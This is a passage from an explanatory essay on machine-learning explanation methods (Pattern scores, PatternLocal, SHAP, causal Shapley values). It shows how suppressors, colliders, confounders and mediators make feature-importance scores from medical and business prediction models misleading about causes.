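The 2014 paper also proposed a remedy, known as the Pattern method. A predictive model works backwards from measurements to the outcome, so its weights include whatever corrections the measurements need. The Pattern method converts these weights into a forward model, which describes how the measurements vary with the signal that the model has extracted. For a linear model with weights $w$, the scores are

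$$a = \mathrm{Cov}(X)\,w, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\big(X_j, f(X)\big).$$

Some versions also divide by the variance of the output. In Example A, $X_1$ scores 0.91 and $X_2$ scores exactly 0. The model has subtracted all the noise that $X_2$ could predict, so its output no longer correlates with $X_2$.

The suppressor's Pattern score is therefore zero only if the model makes the full correction, which a penalty on large weights can prevent. If the weight on $X_1$ stays at 0.70 but the weight on $X_2$ shrinks to half its best value, the suppressor's score becomes 0.18. If the model ignores $X_2$, the score rises to 0.36. The score increases as the model relies less on the suppressor, so a feature can have a positive Pattern score without being associated with the outcome. A positive score also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. For the sepsis model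 $2P$, the blood pressure reading gets 1.8 even though the model doesn't use it, and the pulse gets 2.

Clark and colleagues' PatternGAM adapts this idea to additive models. It takes the model's curve for a feature, such as age, and fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the value of that curve alone. It then rescales the curve by the fitted coefficient. If the feature has no association with the outcome, the coefficient is close to zero and the rescaled curve is nearly flat.

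In slides on the same paper, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use PatternGAM to predict deaths in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They distinguish three kinds of feature that the original curves would misrepresent. The first kind is uninformative about mortality but helps the model remove noise. The second is somewhat informative, but the model uses it in the opposite direction from its association with death. The third predicts death on its own, but the full model does not use it.

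PatternLocal applies the method to individual predictions of nonlinear models. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, start with a local linear approximation of the model, such as one produced by LIME. They take real training examples, give more weight to those near the case being explained, and compute how each feature varies with the approximation's output. They use that output rather than the true outcome because using the true outcome would explain the task instead of the model.

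They test the method on a problem with three features:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d, \qquad y = \mathrm{sign}(s_1 s_2).$$

The signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the noise $d$ are independent and normally distributed. A model can recover the signals from $x_1 - x_3$ and $x_2 + x_3$, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. In simulations, LIME, KernelSHAP and the gradient gave $x_3$ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

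Gjølbye and colleagues also present a proof that the suppressor's score is exactly zero, whatever the width of the neighbourhood. However, the proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset, and weighting nearby examples more heavily changes them. One example is the simpler model $X_1 - X_2$, where $X_1 = S + D$, $X_2 = D$, and $S$ and $D$ are independent with variance 1. If the weights follow a normal curve of variance 1 around the case, the suppressor's score is half the size of the informative feature's. If the variance is 100, it is about 1% of the informative feature's. The method needs a neighbourhood small enough to describe the model locally but large enough to preserve the correlations that identify a suppressor.

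### Tests with known answers

Researchers test how often explanation methods credit uninformative features by building datasets in which they know which features are informative. For *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) created image tasks with one linear and three nonlinear relationships between pixels and labels. In the linear task, each image contains either a T-shaped or an L-shaped block pattern against random noise. Smoothing the noise makes neighbouring pixels correlate. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such tests, explains that this turns some background pixels into suppressors, which have no relationship to the label but carry information about the noise covering the shape. On the *XAI-TRIS* tasks, popular explanation methods were often no better at locating the informative pixels than random scores or simple edge detectors.

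Gjølbye and colleagues evaluated PatternLocal on 40,000 such images of 64 by 64 pixels, using networks with at least 90% accuracy. They measured, among other things, the share of importance that fell outside the true shape. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other methods in most of the nonlinear tests. When shapes could move and rotate against smoothed noise, it beat the other explanation methods, but the edge detectors matched or surpassed it. Edge detectors have an advantage with sharp-edged blocks, but they failed on examples from a second dataset of 7,500 brain scans with artificial lesions.

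These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would work in practice. The researchers tuned every explanation method's settings by comparing its output with the known correct pixels. That makes the comparison between methods fair, but someone explaining a real scan doesn't know which pixels are correct. PatternLocal also needs representative training data and images that line up with one another, as standardised medical scans do.

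Explanations can highlight uninformative pixels for reasons other than suppression. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from cats. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. In another set it appeared on half of each, and a third set had no watermarks. Explanations gave watermarks in the test images significant importance whichever set the network had trained on. The watermarks received much less importance when the researchers encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to associate it with dogs.

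These experiments don't show how common the problem is in hospital models, because the researchers added the suppressors and watermarks themselves. The 2021 paper that proposed the association criterion acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields. It recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

### When a non-zero score is correct

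The models in these examples use the suppressor. If a clerk enters the wrong birth year, the blood pressure model's output changes, so an explanation of its computation should credit age. If an engineer deleted $X_2$ from the classifier in Example A because its Pattern score was zero, the classifier's accuracy would fall by ten percentage points.

The correction can also fail at another hospital if the noise in the same two measurements is uncorrelated there. The classifier would then subtract irrelevant noise, and its accuracy would fall to 81%, below the 87% possible with $X_1$ alone. To anticipate this failure, an engineer must know that the model uses $X_2$. Haufe and colleagues treat the association property as necessary for diagnosing models, but a score of zero for $X_2$ would be harmful here because it would hide the model's use of that feature. They do accept that different people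 need different explanations, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which ones the model uses.

An auditor checking for discrimination needs to know more than whether a model gives weight to sex. Suppose a hiring test underestimates women's ability by ten points, and a model adds the ten points back. An explanation of the model's computation would correctly report that it gives weight to sex. But that weight removes a difference between men's and women's test scores that has nothing to do with ability, so the auditor would be wrong to take the explanation's score for sex as evidence that the model rates one sex as more able.

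The association property can also require a score of zero for features that are informative only in combination. Suppose a disease occurs in people who carry exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Carriers and non-carriers of either variant have the same 50% risk, so both variants must score zero, although together they determine who gets the disease. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) makes this objection to scoring features one at a time. In the PatternLocal test, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also each independent of the label, so the method gives the expected answer only by violating the property as stated.

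A suppressor can be informative in combination as well. Martin and Haufe describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, whatever they eat, and the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. For a reading of 125, the probability of diabetes is about 96% if $C = 20$ but only 3% if $C = 60$, because a larger breakfast would account for much of the high reading. Conditional Shapley values accordingly tend to be negative for a large breakfast.

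A doctor who already has the glucose reading should want to know about the breakfast, and the negative score correctly reflects how the breakfast changes the diagnosis. If the doctor takes the score to mean that people who eat large breakfasts are less likely to have diabetes, the score is a false positive.

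## Can a correct explanation of an accurate model be wrong about causes?

Martin and Haufe point out that the misleading negative score for a large breakfast remains even if one computes the Shapley values exactly. Breakfast and diabetes both affect the glucose reading, which makes the reading what statisticians call a collider. Comparing patients with the same reading creates a link between breakfast and diabetes that does not exist in the whole population.

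Other causal structures besides colliders can make associations differ from causal effects. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation of kidney disease that also contains a confounder and a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects the outcome. They wrote the causal graph themselves, so they could compare the explanation with the true causal relationships.

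### A mediator, a collider and a confounder in one model

The graph has three parts:

$$\text{smoking} \to \text{hypertension} \to \text{kidney disease}$$

$$\text{age} \to \text{kidney disease}, \qquad \text{age} \to \text{hospital admission} \leftarrow \text{kidney disease}$$

$$\text{insulin prescription} \leftarrow \text{diabetes} \to \text{kidney disease}$$

Every arrow stands for a positive effect. Smoking, hypertension (high blood pressure), age and diabetes all raise the risk of kidney disease, while insulin has no effect on it. Carriero and colleagues used smoking, hypertension, age and insulin as the model's features, left out diabetes, and included only patients in hospital.

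They trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated patients and tested it on 100,000 new ones. Its AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.80, which means the model gives a random patient with kidney disease a higher risk than a random patient without it 80% of the time. The predicted risks also matched how often patients had the disease. But the model's SHAP scores described the causes poorly.

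| Feature | True effect on kidney disease | SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | None | Most important, and raises the prediction |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the prediction |
| Smoking | Raises the risk through hypertension | Least important |

Smoking ranks last because, in this simulation, it harms the kidneys only by raising blood pressure. The model already has the patient's blood pressure, so smoking adds no further information. Suppose smoking $S$ and blood pressure $H$ are both measured in standard deviations and correlate at 0.6, and the outcome is $Y = H$ plus noise. Raising $S$ by 1 then raises $Y$ by 0.6 on average. But the best model is $f = H$, so smoking's interventional score is 0 for a patient with $S = H = 1$.

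The conditional method gives smoking 0.3, half of its true effect. But it would also give 0.3 to a harmless symptom of high blood pressure, such as a headache, if the symptom correlated with blood pressure at 0.6. The interventional method gives smoking zero, which is correct for the narrower question of what smoking does to the kidneys while blood pressure stays the same, but a patient thinking of giving up smoking wants to know the whole effect.

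The sign for age is wrong because both age and kidney disease make people more likely to go to hospital. Suppose 100 of 1,000 younger people and 200 of 1,000 older people have kidney disease. Among the younger people, 30% of those with the disease and 5% of the others go to hospital. Among the older people, the figures are 50% and 30%. The hospital then has 75 younger patients, 30 of whom (40%) have kidney disease, and 340 older patients, 100 of whom (29%) have it. Older people are twice as likely to have the disease, but the hospital's records show the opposite pattern because so many older people come in for other reasons.

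This reversal depends on the admission rates. Kidney disease multiplies a younger person's chance of admission by six, but an older person's by less than two. If the multiplier were the same at both ages, kidney disease would still be more common among older hospital patients.

The negative score for age is accurate for hospital patients, and Carriero and colleagues say that age could be worth keeping as a predictor in a model for similar hospitals. They therefore warn against judging a model by whether its explanation looks medically sensible. The bias is also harder to notice than in the breakfast example, where the collider was a feature that an analyst could remove. Every patient in this file is in hospital, so admission doesn't appear as a column.

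Insulin ranks first because doctors prescribe it for diabetes, which damages the kidneys. The model has no column for diabetes and uses the prescription as a substitute. Diabetes is a confounder, like circulatory failure in the sepsis example. Carriero and colleagues expect insulin would probably lose its importance if the hospital recorded diabetes. Stopping the insulin would not protect patients' kidneys and would probably make their health worse.

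The same errors can occur without SHAP or a complex model. In epidemiology, reading every coefficient in a regression as a causal effect is called the Table 2 fallacy, after the table where medical papers often print the coefficients. The assumptions behind a causal reading usually hold for at most one variable, such as the treatment under study. For example, a model that estimates the whole effect of smoking must leave out hypertension, so it cannot estimate the effect of hypertension.

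Carriero and colleagues chose the graph to produce these errors, so their simulation proves that an accurate model can have badly misleading scores, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

The best-known real case dates from the mid-1990s, when a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described what had happened in the project and reanalysed one of its datasets.

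Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a *lower* risk of dying than other patients.

The pattern in the records was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a later pneumonia model with the same pattern and offers earlier and more intensive care only as a possible reason.

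The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients. But they could not read the network, so they could not tell what else it had learned. It might have given pregnant women a low risk because they also received aggressive treatment. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

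Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalised additive model with some pairwise terms to the records of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that more aggressive care explained the last two as well. Anyone can read this model's curves directly, so these patterns cannot come from a faulty explanation method.

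Suppose that 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among patients with asthma, 20% would die under ordinary care, but hospitals give all of them intensive care, and only 5% die. A model trained on the hospitals' records learns a risk of 5% for asthma patients. That figure is right for an insurer who expects hospitals to keep treating these patients the same way. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthma patient home needs the 20% figure, which the records do not contain because every asthma patient received intensive care. Caruana likewise says the pneumonia model is good for insurers but needs repair before hospitals use it for admissions.

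The claim that asthma lowers the risk of death could even be causally true, as long as asthma keeps getting people into intensive care. It becomes false if a hospital uses the model to decide who receives that care. None of the 46 features described treatment, so the model could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the care that patients received because of it.

Experts can repair an additive model by deleting its asthma term or replacing it with a positive one. *Interpretability, Then What?* deletes the term and calls this a conservative edit, since the true risk for asthma patients may be above average. Experts can't get the right value from the records, and Caruana notes that collecting the data they would need would be unethical. He also advises keeping such features in the model. Without the asthma column, the model could learn part of the same pattern from a related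 one, such as wheezing, where an expert might not notice it.

### Which scores would mislead a subscription company?

The SHAP software's documentation includes a warning against causal readings, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP's creator, Scott Lundberg. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product and trained an XGBoost model to predict who would renew. The model's eight features left out two variables that affect renewal: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer has run into.

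| Feature | SHAP scores | True effect on renewal | Reason for the match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive | Independent of everything else that affects renewal |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Salespeople give larger discounts to customers with less need |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
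| Ad spending | Positive | None | Ad spending follows monthly usage and recent upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive but too small | Positive | Much of the credit goes to the customer's other interactions |

A manager can soundly draw a causal conclusion only from the first row. The health of the economy is unrelated to the other recorded features, which an analyst can check in the data, and to the customer's need for the product, which an analyst would have to know from outside the data. The discount, ad spending and the number of bugs reported were the model's three most important features, and their scores were all misleading about causes.

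A finance team could still use the model to forecast revenue, because customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew and the forecast doesn't depend on why. Dillon and colleagues imagine how the chief engineer would react to hearing that the company should add bugs to keep its customers. The positive score for ad spending is more dangerous because it seems plausible, so the company might discover the mistake only after spending more on advertising.

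Ad spending also differs from the discount in that the company has recorded its confounders, which are monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade. Dillon and colleagues therefore tried double machine learning, a method from causal inference. One model predicts ad spending from the possible confounders, and a second predicts renewal from them. The method then checks whether the part of ad spending that the first model could not predict is related to the part of renewal that the second could not. They found no evidence that ad spending affects renewal ($p = 0.85$), which is correct. When they applied the same method to the discount, it wrongly estimated a large negative effect, because it can adjust only for recorded confounders and the company had not recorded the customer's need.

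Sales calls have a different problem. In the simulation's code, each extra call adds about 0.038 to the score that determines the probability of renewal. Of this, 0.005 is direct, 0.015 comes through an additional interaction with the customer, and 0.018 comes from increasing the customer's perceived need for the product. Interactions are a mediator, as hypertension was for smoking, and the model attributes most of the calls' effect to them. Dillon and colleagues show that the explanation scores come closer to the true effect in a model that uses sales calls alone.

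When it is unclear whether to control for a feature, they recommend doing so, arguing that unnecessary controls tend to hide real effects while missing controls tend to create false ones. This advice doesn't account for colliders. In the breakfast example, controlling for the glucose reading made a large breakfast appear to protect against diabetes.

### How often do explanations recover the known drivers?

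Other simulations measure how closely explanations match the process that generated the data. *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes one that used synthetic datasets with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The target was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence plots and permutation importance to each. They then compared the feature rankings with the ranking of the true weights, and repeated the procedure 500 times.

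When the features were independent, the rankings agreed almost perfectly. With correlated features, the median rank correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the list or out of the top ten. The median absolute correlation over all pairs of features was about 0.20, which Cickovic and Serafino describe as mild. A smaller number of pairs had stronger correlations, and these may account for much of the disagreement between rankings.

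They conclude that explanation methods make it hard to identify what drives a model's behaviour. The comparison can't establish this, because it takes the correct ranking from the process that generated the data, and the fitted models may have learned different weights. If a linear model had learned exactly the right weights for features with equal variances, interventional SHAP, partial dependence plots and permutation importance would all rank the features by the size of their weights, however strongly the features were correlated. Poor agreement may therefore mean that the models had divided the weight differently from the true process, as $2P$ and $2B$ did for each other's patients. If so, a faithful explanation of those models should differ from the true ranking.

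Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP and LIME against known effects. They simulated 5,000 loan applications with a linear approval rule and trained a neural network that reached an AUROC of 0.93. Their example is John, a fictional married applicant with no late payments. His largest positive SHAP score was for late payments, which count against an applicant under the true rule, and his largest negative score was for being married, which counts slightly in an applicant's favour.

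Only one of these two scores is a mistake. In a linear model, an interventional score is the feature's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. The average applicant had 12 late payments and John had none, so a negative weight correctly produces a positive score, meaning that his clean record helped him. But John is married and only half of the applicants are, so he is above average on that feature, and a positive weight should have produced a positive score. Either the network had learned the wrong effect for marriage or SHAP misdescribed the network, and comparing the score with the approval rule cannot show which.

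The same arithmetic explains much of the study's most striking result. For a sample of 100 applicants, SHAP scores matched the signs and order of the true effects no better than random numbers did. In 100 further datasets with independent features, the signs generally matched less than half the time when there were more than about 20 features, although the models were 82% to 99% accurate. Even a perfect explanation of a perfect model would score about half on this test, because roughly half of all feature values lie below the average, which reverses the sign of the score. The result is therefore a good reason not to read the sign of a SHAP score as the direction of an effect, but weak evidence that the scores were inaccurate.

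Ragodos and colleagues recognise this and divide each score by the value's distance from the average. In the loan data, this raised the average rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. Agreement also improved when they made the features independent of one another. Mediators probably explain part of the remaining gap. A longer credit history raises an applicant's credit score, which makes approval more likely, and Ragodos and colleagues count this indirect effect as part of the true effect. But a model that already has the credit score as an input gives credit history only the direct part of the effect.

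Changing SHAP's value function does not reliably make its attributions match causal effects. *Causal SHAP* (2025) compares methods on synthetic heart disease data in which a diet score had a true effect of 0.55. A version of SHAP that treats the features as independent gave −0.55, and one that accounts for their correlations gave 1.31.

### Which errors shrink with more data?

Ragodos and colleagues used the loan data to test whether a better model would have learned the right causes. They compared three neural networks, with AUROCs of 0.60, 0.93 and 0.99. The explanations of the more accurate networks came closer to the true effects on every measure. But even for the best network, which made almost no errors in ranking the applicants, SHAP and LIME gave some features the wrong sign.

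Errors due to chance shrink as the number of records grows. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model, the predicted risk fell after the age of 100, which they attribute to mild overfitting because very few patients were older than 95. The risk also jumped at about 86, and they suggest training on another sample to see whether the jump persists. If it did, chance would be unlikely to explain it, but the cause might still be something other than age itself. For example, doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes a jump at almost the same age in its own model, and says that finding the true effect of age would require further causal experiments and analysis.

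The false credit for ad spending should shrink too. Once a model has the monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, ad spending adds no information about renewal, so the most accurate possible model ignores it. The improvement would be slow because the algorithm needs a great deal of data to tell ad spending and monthly usage apart. According to the simulation's code, nine out of ten customers have not had a recent upgrade, and for them ad spending is always between 90% and 99% of monthly usage.

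Sometimes the data give no reason to rank one feature above the other. Caraker and colleagues show that equally accurate models can rank features in opposite orders, and they extend this result to conditional scores for correlated features that have equal causal effects and the same position in the causal graph.

More records of the same kind do not reduce confounding. As the data grows, a flexible model that minimises squared error approaches $E[Y \mid X = x]$, the average outcome among people with the same feature values. The causal question is about $E[Y \mid do(X = x)]$, the average outcome if everyone's features were set to $x$. Confounding can make these two averages differ, and the difference does not depend on the number of records.

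In the sepsis example, suppose a researcher predicts the outcome from the drop in blood pressure alone. With 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the weight typically runs from about 1.67 to 2.13. With 10,000 patients, it narrows to between 1.87 and 1.92, but the true causal effect is 0. The extra patients only make the researcher more confident in a number that doesn't measure the effect of treatment.

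| Source of the error | Example | With more records of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Chance patterns in small groups | Risk of death falling after age 100 | Shrinks |
| A recorded feature standing in for its causes | Ad spending | Shrinks, but slowly |
| An unmeasured confounder | Insulin, discounts | Stays |
| Selection of the patients | Age in the hospital data | Stays |
| A mediator among the features | Smoking, sales calls | Stays |
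| Treatment that depends on the feature | Asthma | Stays |

More data can even make the explanation more misleading about the causal effect of smoking. A model trained on a small sample may give smoking some weight by accident. As the sample grows, that weight approaches zero, because the best prediction needs only blood pressure.

Selecting models by accuracy can also preserve a misleading feature. If an engineer removed insulin from the kidney model, the model would become less accurate, because insulin carries information about diabetes that the other features lack. Suppose a hospital corrected its pneumonia model to give asthma patients a high risk. The corrected model would look worse than the original when tested on records from hospitals that send these patients to intensive care, because most of the asthma patients it labelled high-risk would have survived.

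A different kind of data can correct errors that more rows of the same data cannot. A column for diabetes would correct the score for insulin, and records of people outside hospital would correct the score for age. But adding a column can also create an error, as hypertension did for smoking and the glucose reading did for breakfast. An analyst needs the causal graph to predict whether a new column will correct an error or create one, and Martin and Haufe note that the graph cannot in general be recovered from observations alone.

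## Does adding causal knowledge turn an explanation of the model into one of the world?

Even if the data cannot supply a causal graph, an analyst may have one from another source. We know, for example, that the season affects the weather and not the reverse. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, show that with enough such knowledge, an ordinary partial dependence plot can estimate a real causal effect.

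In symbols, the plot for a feature $X_j$ is the model's average prediction over the other features, $X_{-j}$:

$$PD_j(x) = E\big[f(x, X_{-j})\big].$$

Zhao and Hastie noticed that this is the formula for Pearl's back-door adjustment, a standard way to remove confounding from observational data:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_j = x)] = E_{X_{-j}}\Big[E[Y \mid X_j = x, X_{-j}]\Big].$$

If the model's prediction equals $E[Y \mid X]$, the right-hand sides are identical. The plot then shows what the average outcome would be if somebody set everyone's $X_j$ to $x$, provided the adjustment is valid.

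The adjustment is valid if the other features meet the back-door criterion. According to the survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, they must include no effects of $X_j$, and they must block every path between $X_j$ and $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $X_j$, such as $B \leftarrow L \to Y$ in the sepsis example. Zhao (2024) adds in a talk about a related kind of plot, *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models"*, that the data must also cover the combinations of values being averaged over. Strongly correlated features come close to breaking that condition.

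Suppose the hospital could measure circulatory failure, $L$. The best model would then be $2L$, which does not use the pulse or the drop in blood pressure. Its plot for blood pressure would be flat, which matches the true effect of 0 in this example.

Without $L$, the best model is almost exactly $P + B$, and its plot for blood pressure is a straight line with a slope of 1. This is false as a causal claim about patients, because the true effect is still 0. The model is as good a predictor as these two features allow, so the error comes entirely from the path through $L$. Adjusting for the pulse does not block that path, because the pulse is only a noisy sign of circulatory failure.

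The criterion applies to each feature separately, so one plot can be causal while another from the same model is not. In the kidney simulation, for example, a plot for smoking fails the criterion because the model also includes hypertension, which is an effect of smoking.

### Changing an input and changing a patient

Zhao separates explaining a machine from explaining the real world. A machine has no unmeasured confounding, because its output depends only on its inputs. Entering a value of $B$ that is 1 higher raises the output of $P + B$ by 1, whatever the state of the patient's circulation. The plot with a slope of 1 therefore correctly describes the causal effect of $B$ on the machine's output.

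Much of the work on "causal" explanation concerns effects of this kind. In *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, Khademi and Honavar (2020) treat each input like a medical treatment and the model's output as the outcome, then estimate the effect with methods designed for observational studies. They also say that a causal network equivalent to a trained model cannot contain information the model lacks. So redrawing $P + B$ as a causal diagram would not reveal $L$.

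Confounding can affect even an explanation of the model if the explanation uses features other than the model's inputs. An image classifier takes in pixels, but a radiologist wants an explanation in terms of findings such as fluid in the lung. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes a disease that produces several findings, only some of which affect the pixels that determine the output. The other findings still correlate with the output, because the disease causes both. The paper also shows that a finding that affects the output can have a Shapley value of zero if the calculation leaves out an unmeasured cause.

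If a doctor changed a patient's real blood pressure, the pulse might respond, and the model would then receive a new pulse as well. Typing a new blood pressure into the software changes only that input. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) distinguishes the total effect on the model's output, which includes the effect of any resulting changes in other features, from the natural direct effect, which leaves those features at the values they had before the intervention. A partial dependence plot shows the natural direct effect. Plotting the total effect requires a causal model of how the features influence one another, and the plot still describes the model's output rather than what happens to the patient.

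### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, apply the total effect to Shapley values. Their value function is

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big],$$

where the do-operator acts on the real features, and the unknown features respond as the causal graph dictates. The rest of the Shapley formula stays the same.

The model $2P$ predicts 2 for the patient with $P = B = 1$. At least three causal graphs can produce the correlation of 0.9 between pulse and blood pressure. If a hidden condition causes both, or if the pulse causes the pressure drop, setting $B = 1$ leaves the pulse at its average and the expected output at 0, so blood pressure contributes nothing whether it comes first or second. But if the pressure drop raises the pulse, setting $B = 1$ raises the expected pulse to 0.9 and the expected output to 1.8. Blood pressure then adds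 1.8 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.9.

| Causal graph | Expected output after setting $B = 1$ | Causal scores (pulse, blood pressure) | Asymmetric scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0 | (2, 0) | (1.1, 0.9) |
| Pulse causes pressure drop | 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Pressure drop causes pulse | 1.8 | (1.1, 0.9) | (0.2, 1.8) |

The interventional scores are $(2, 0)$ and the conditional scores are $(1.1, 0.9)$ whichever graph is right. The causal scores match the interventional scores when blood pressure cannot influence the pulse, and the conditional scores when that influence accounts for the whole correlation. Heskes and colleagues also divide each causal score into a direct and an indirect part. When the pressure drop causes the pulse, the 0.9 for blood pressure is entirely indirect, because the model never uses the blood pressure reading.

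The last column shows asymmetric Shapley values, an earlier proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat. As Heskes and colleagues describe it, the method keeps the conditional value function but averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. It needs only a partial causal order. If the pressure drop causes the pulse, blood pressure always goes first and gets 1.8 of the 2 points, which suits a reader who wants to know the root cause. With a hidden common cause, neither feature comes before the other, so the method returns the conditional scores and credits blood pressure for an influence it does not have.

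Asymmetric scores are also sensitive to arrows that have no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature gets a score of ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from one feature to the other, the asymmetric scores become 0 and ½, while the causal scores do not change.

Janzing and colleagues also write their value function with a do-operator, but theirs acts on the algorithm's inputs, not on the real features, and yields the interventional scores. Someone who wants to know how the alarm would respond to a change in the patient needs an intervention on the real features.

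Heskes and colleagues illustrate their method with a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They gave the method a causal order in which the long-term trend comes before the season and the season before the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Interventional scores were nearly the same for both days and mostly credited the temperature. The causal scores also credited the season, so they differed between the cool autumn day and the mild winter day. The case for preferring the causal scores rests on a psychological theory that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal. Heskes and colleagues had no known correct scores to compare with, and they left whether people benefit to future user studies.

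### Effects on the prediction and effects on the outcome

In the sepsis example, the graph with a common cause is the true one. Causal Shapley values computed from it still give the pulse a score of 2, although changing a patient's pulse would not change the outcome. The calculation is correct because the value function contains the model's output $f(X)$, which here is $2P$. If a drug slowed the pulse, that output would fall and the alarm would stop, but the patient's condition would stay the same.

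Heskes and colleagues are not consistent about which effect they mean. Their introduction promises the total effect of a feature on the prediction, and their discussion speaks of its total effect on the target. The two coincide for every set of features $S$ if the model predicts $E[Y \mid X]$ exactly and, in addition,

$$E[Y \mid X = x,\ do(X_S = x_S)] = E[Y \mid X = x].$$

In words, patients with the same readings must have the same expected outcome whether the readings arose naturally or a doctor produced them. The sepsis example breaks this condition. Patients whose pulse and pressure drop are naturally at 1 have an expected outcome of about 2, but if drugs set both readings to 1 in a random group of patients, the expected outcome would be 0. We can know how the features influence each other, which a causal Shapley value requires, without knowing whether something outside the feature list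 influences both the features and the outcome.

Another version, do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the model's output with the outcome itself:

$$v(S) = E\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

For the sepsis patient, the scores are $(0, 0)$, which is the right answer about treatment. But they no longer explain the model, as they don't sum to its prediction of 2 and would be the same if the hospital ran $2B$ instead of $2P$. The zeros also come from the graph, since an analyst who draws no arrow from blood pressure to the outcome has already assumed the answer. If the analyst allows for an arrow, they cannot calculate its strength from the records, because unmeasured circulatory failure confounds the relationship.

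Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, look for conditions under which an ordinary query of the model reveals a cause without a graph. For binary features, they switch one feature from 0 to 1, leave the others alone, and average the change in the prediction over the dataset. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, if four conditions hold:

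- the model reproduces the conditional probabilities in the data precisely;
- every independence in the data reflects the causal graph, so that no effects happen to cancel out;
- no feature is an effect of the outcome;
- there are no unobserved variables.

An analyst can often check the third condition, since doctors usually know which measurements come before the outcome. For a model with 66 features, like the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, this takes 66 judgements about order, while judging the order of every pair of features would take more than 2,000. The result applies only to direct causes, so smoking would correctly score zero in a model that includes hypertension.

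The fourth condition is hard to meet, and Cheng and colleagues relax it by counting more results as successes. If an unobserved direct cause has an observed effect, they call that effect a proxy and accept it in place of the cause. Pulse and blood pressure are both proxies for circulatory failure, and the insulin prescription in the kidney simulation is a proxy for diabetes, so a non-zero result for any of them would count as correct. This is reasonable for their stated purpose of letting experts judge whether a model has picked up something real, but it gives a doctor no reason to treat the proxy.

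### When the method has to find the graph

Later methods differ mainly in what they assign credit to and where they get the causal graph. Shapley Flow (2021) assigns scores to the graph's arrows rather than to the features. These scores show how much of a feature's influence passes through each of the others, but someone has to supply the graph. The method in *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates the graph from the data.

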